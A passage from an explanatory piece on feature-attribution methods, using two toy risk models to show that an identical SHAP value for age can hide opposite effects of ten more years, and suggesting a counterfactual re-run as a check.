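| Risk in model 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Risk in model 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Both models have an average output of 0.4, so the attribution of age for a 50-year-old is +0.2 in both. Any additive method that starts from the average gives this answer, because age is the only feature. But ten more years raise the predicted risk by 0.2 in model 1 and lower it by 0.4 in model 2, and a user cannot tell from the attribution which will happen. A tree with three splits can represent either model, so the problem affects trees as well as neural networks.

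The theorem shows that the methods can fail, but it doesn't show that they fail on most models. For example, if developers force a model's prediction to rise steadily with age, it can't behave like model 2. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's attributions need not add up, but LIME's settings can still make its explanations misleading. Sarpong and Commey read the theorem more broadly, as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep.

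The most practical test is to change the age from 50 to 60 and run the model again. This takes one extra prediction and shows the effect of that particular change. The SHAP value of +0.2 is still correct, but it measures how far this person's age moved the prediction from the average.
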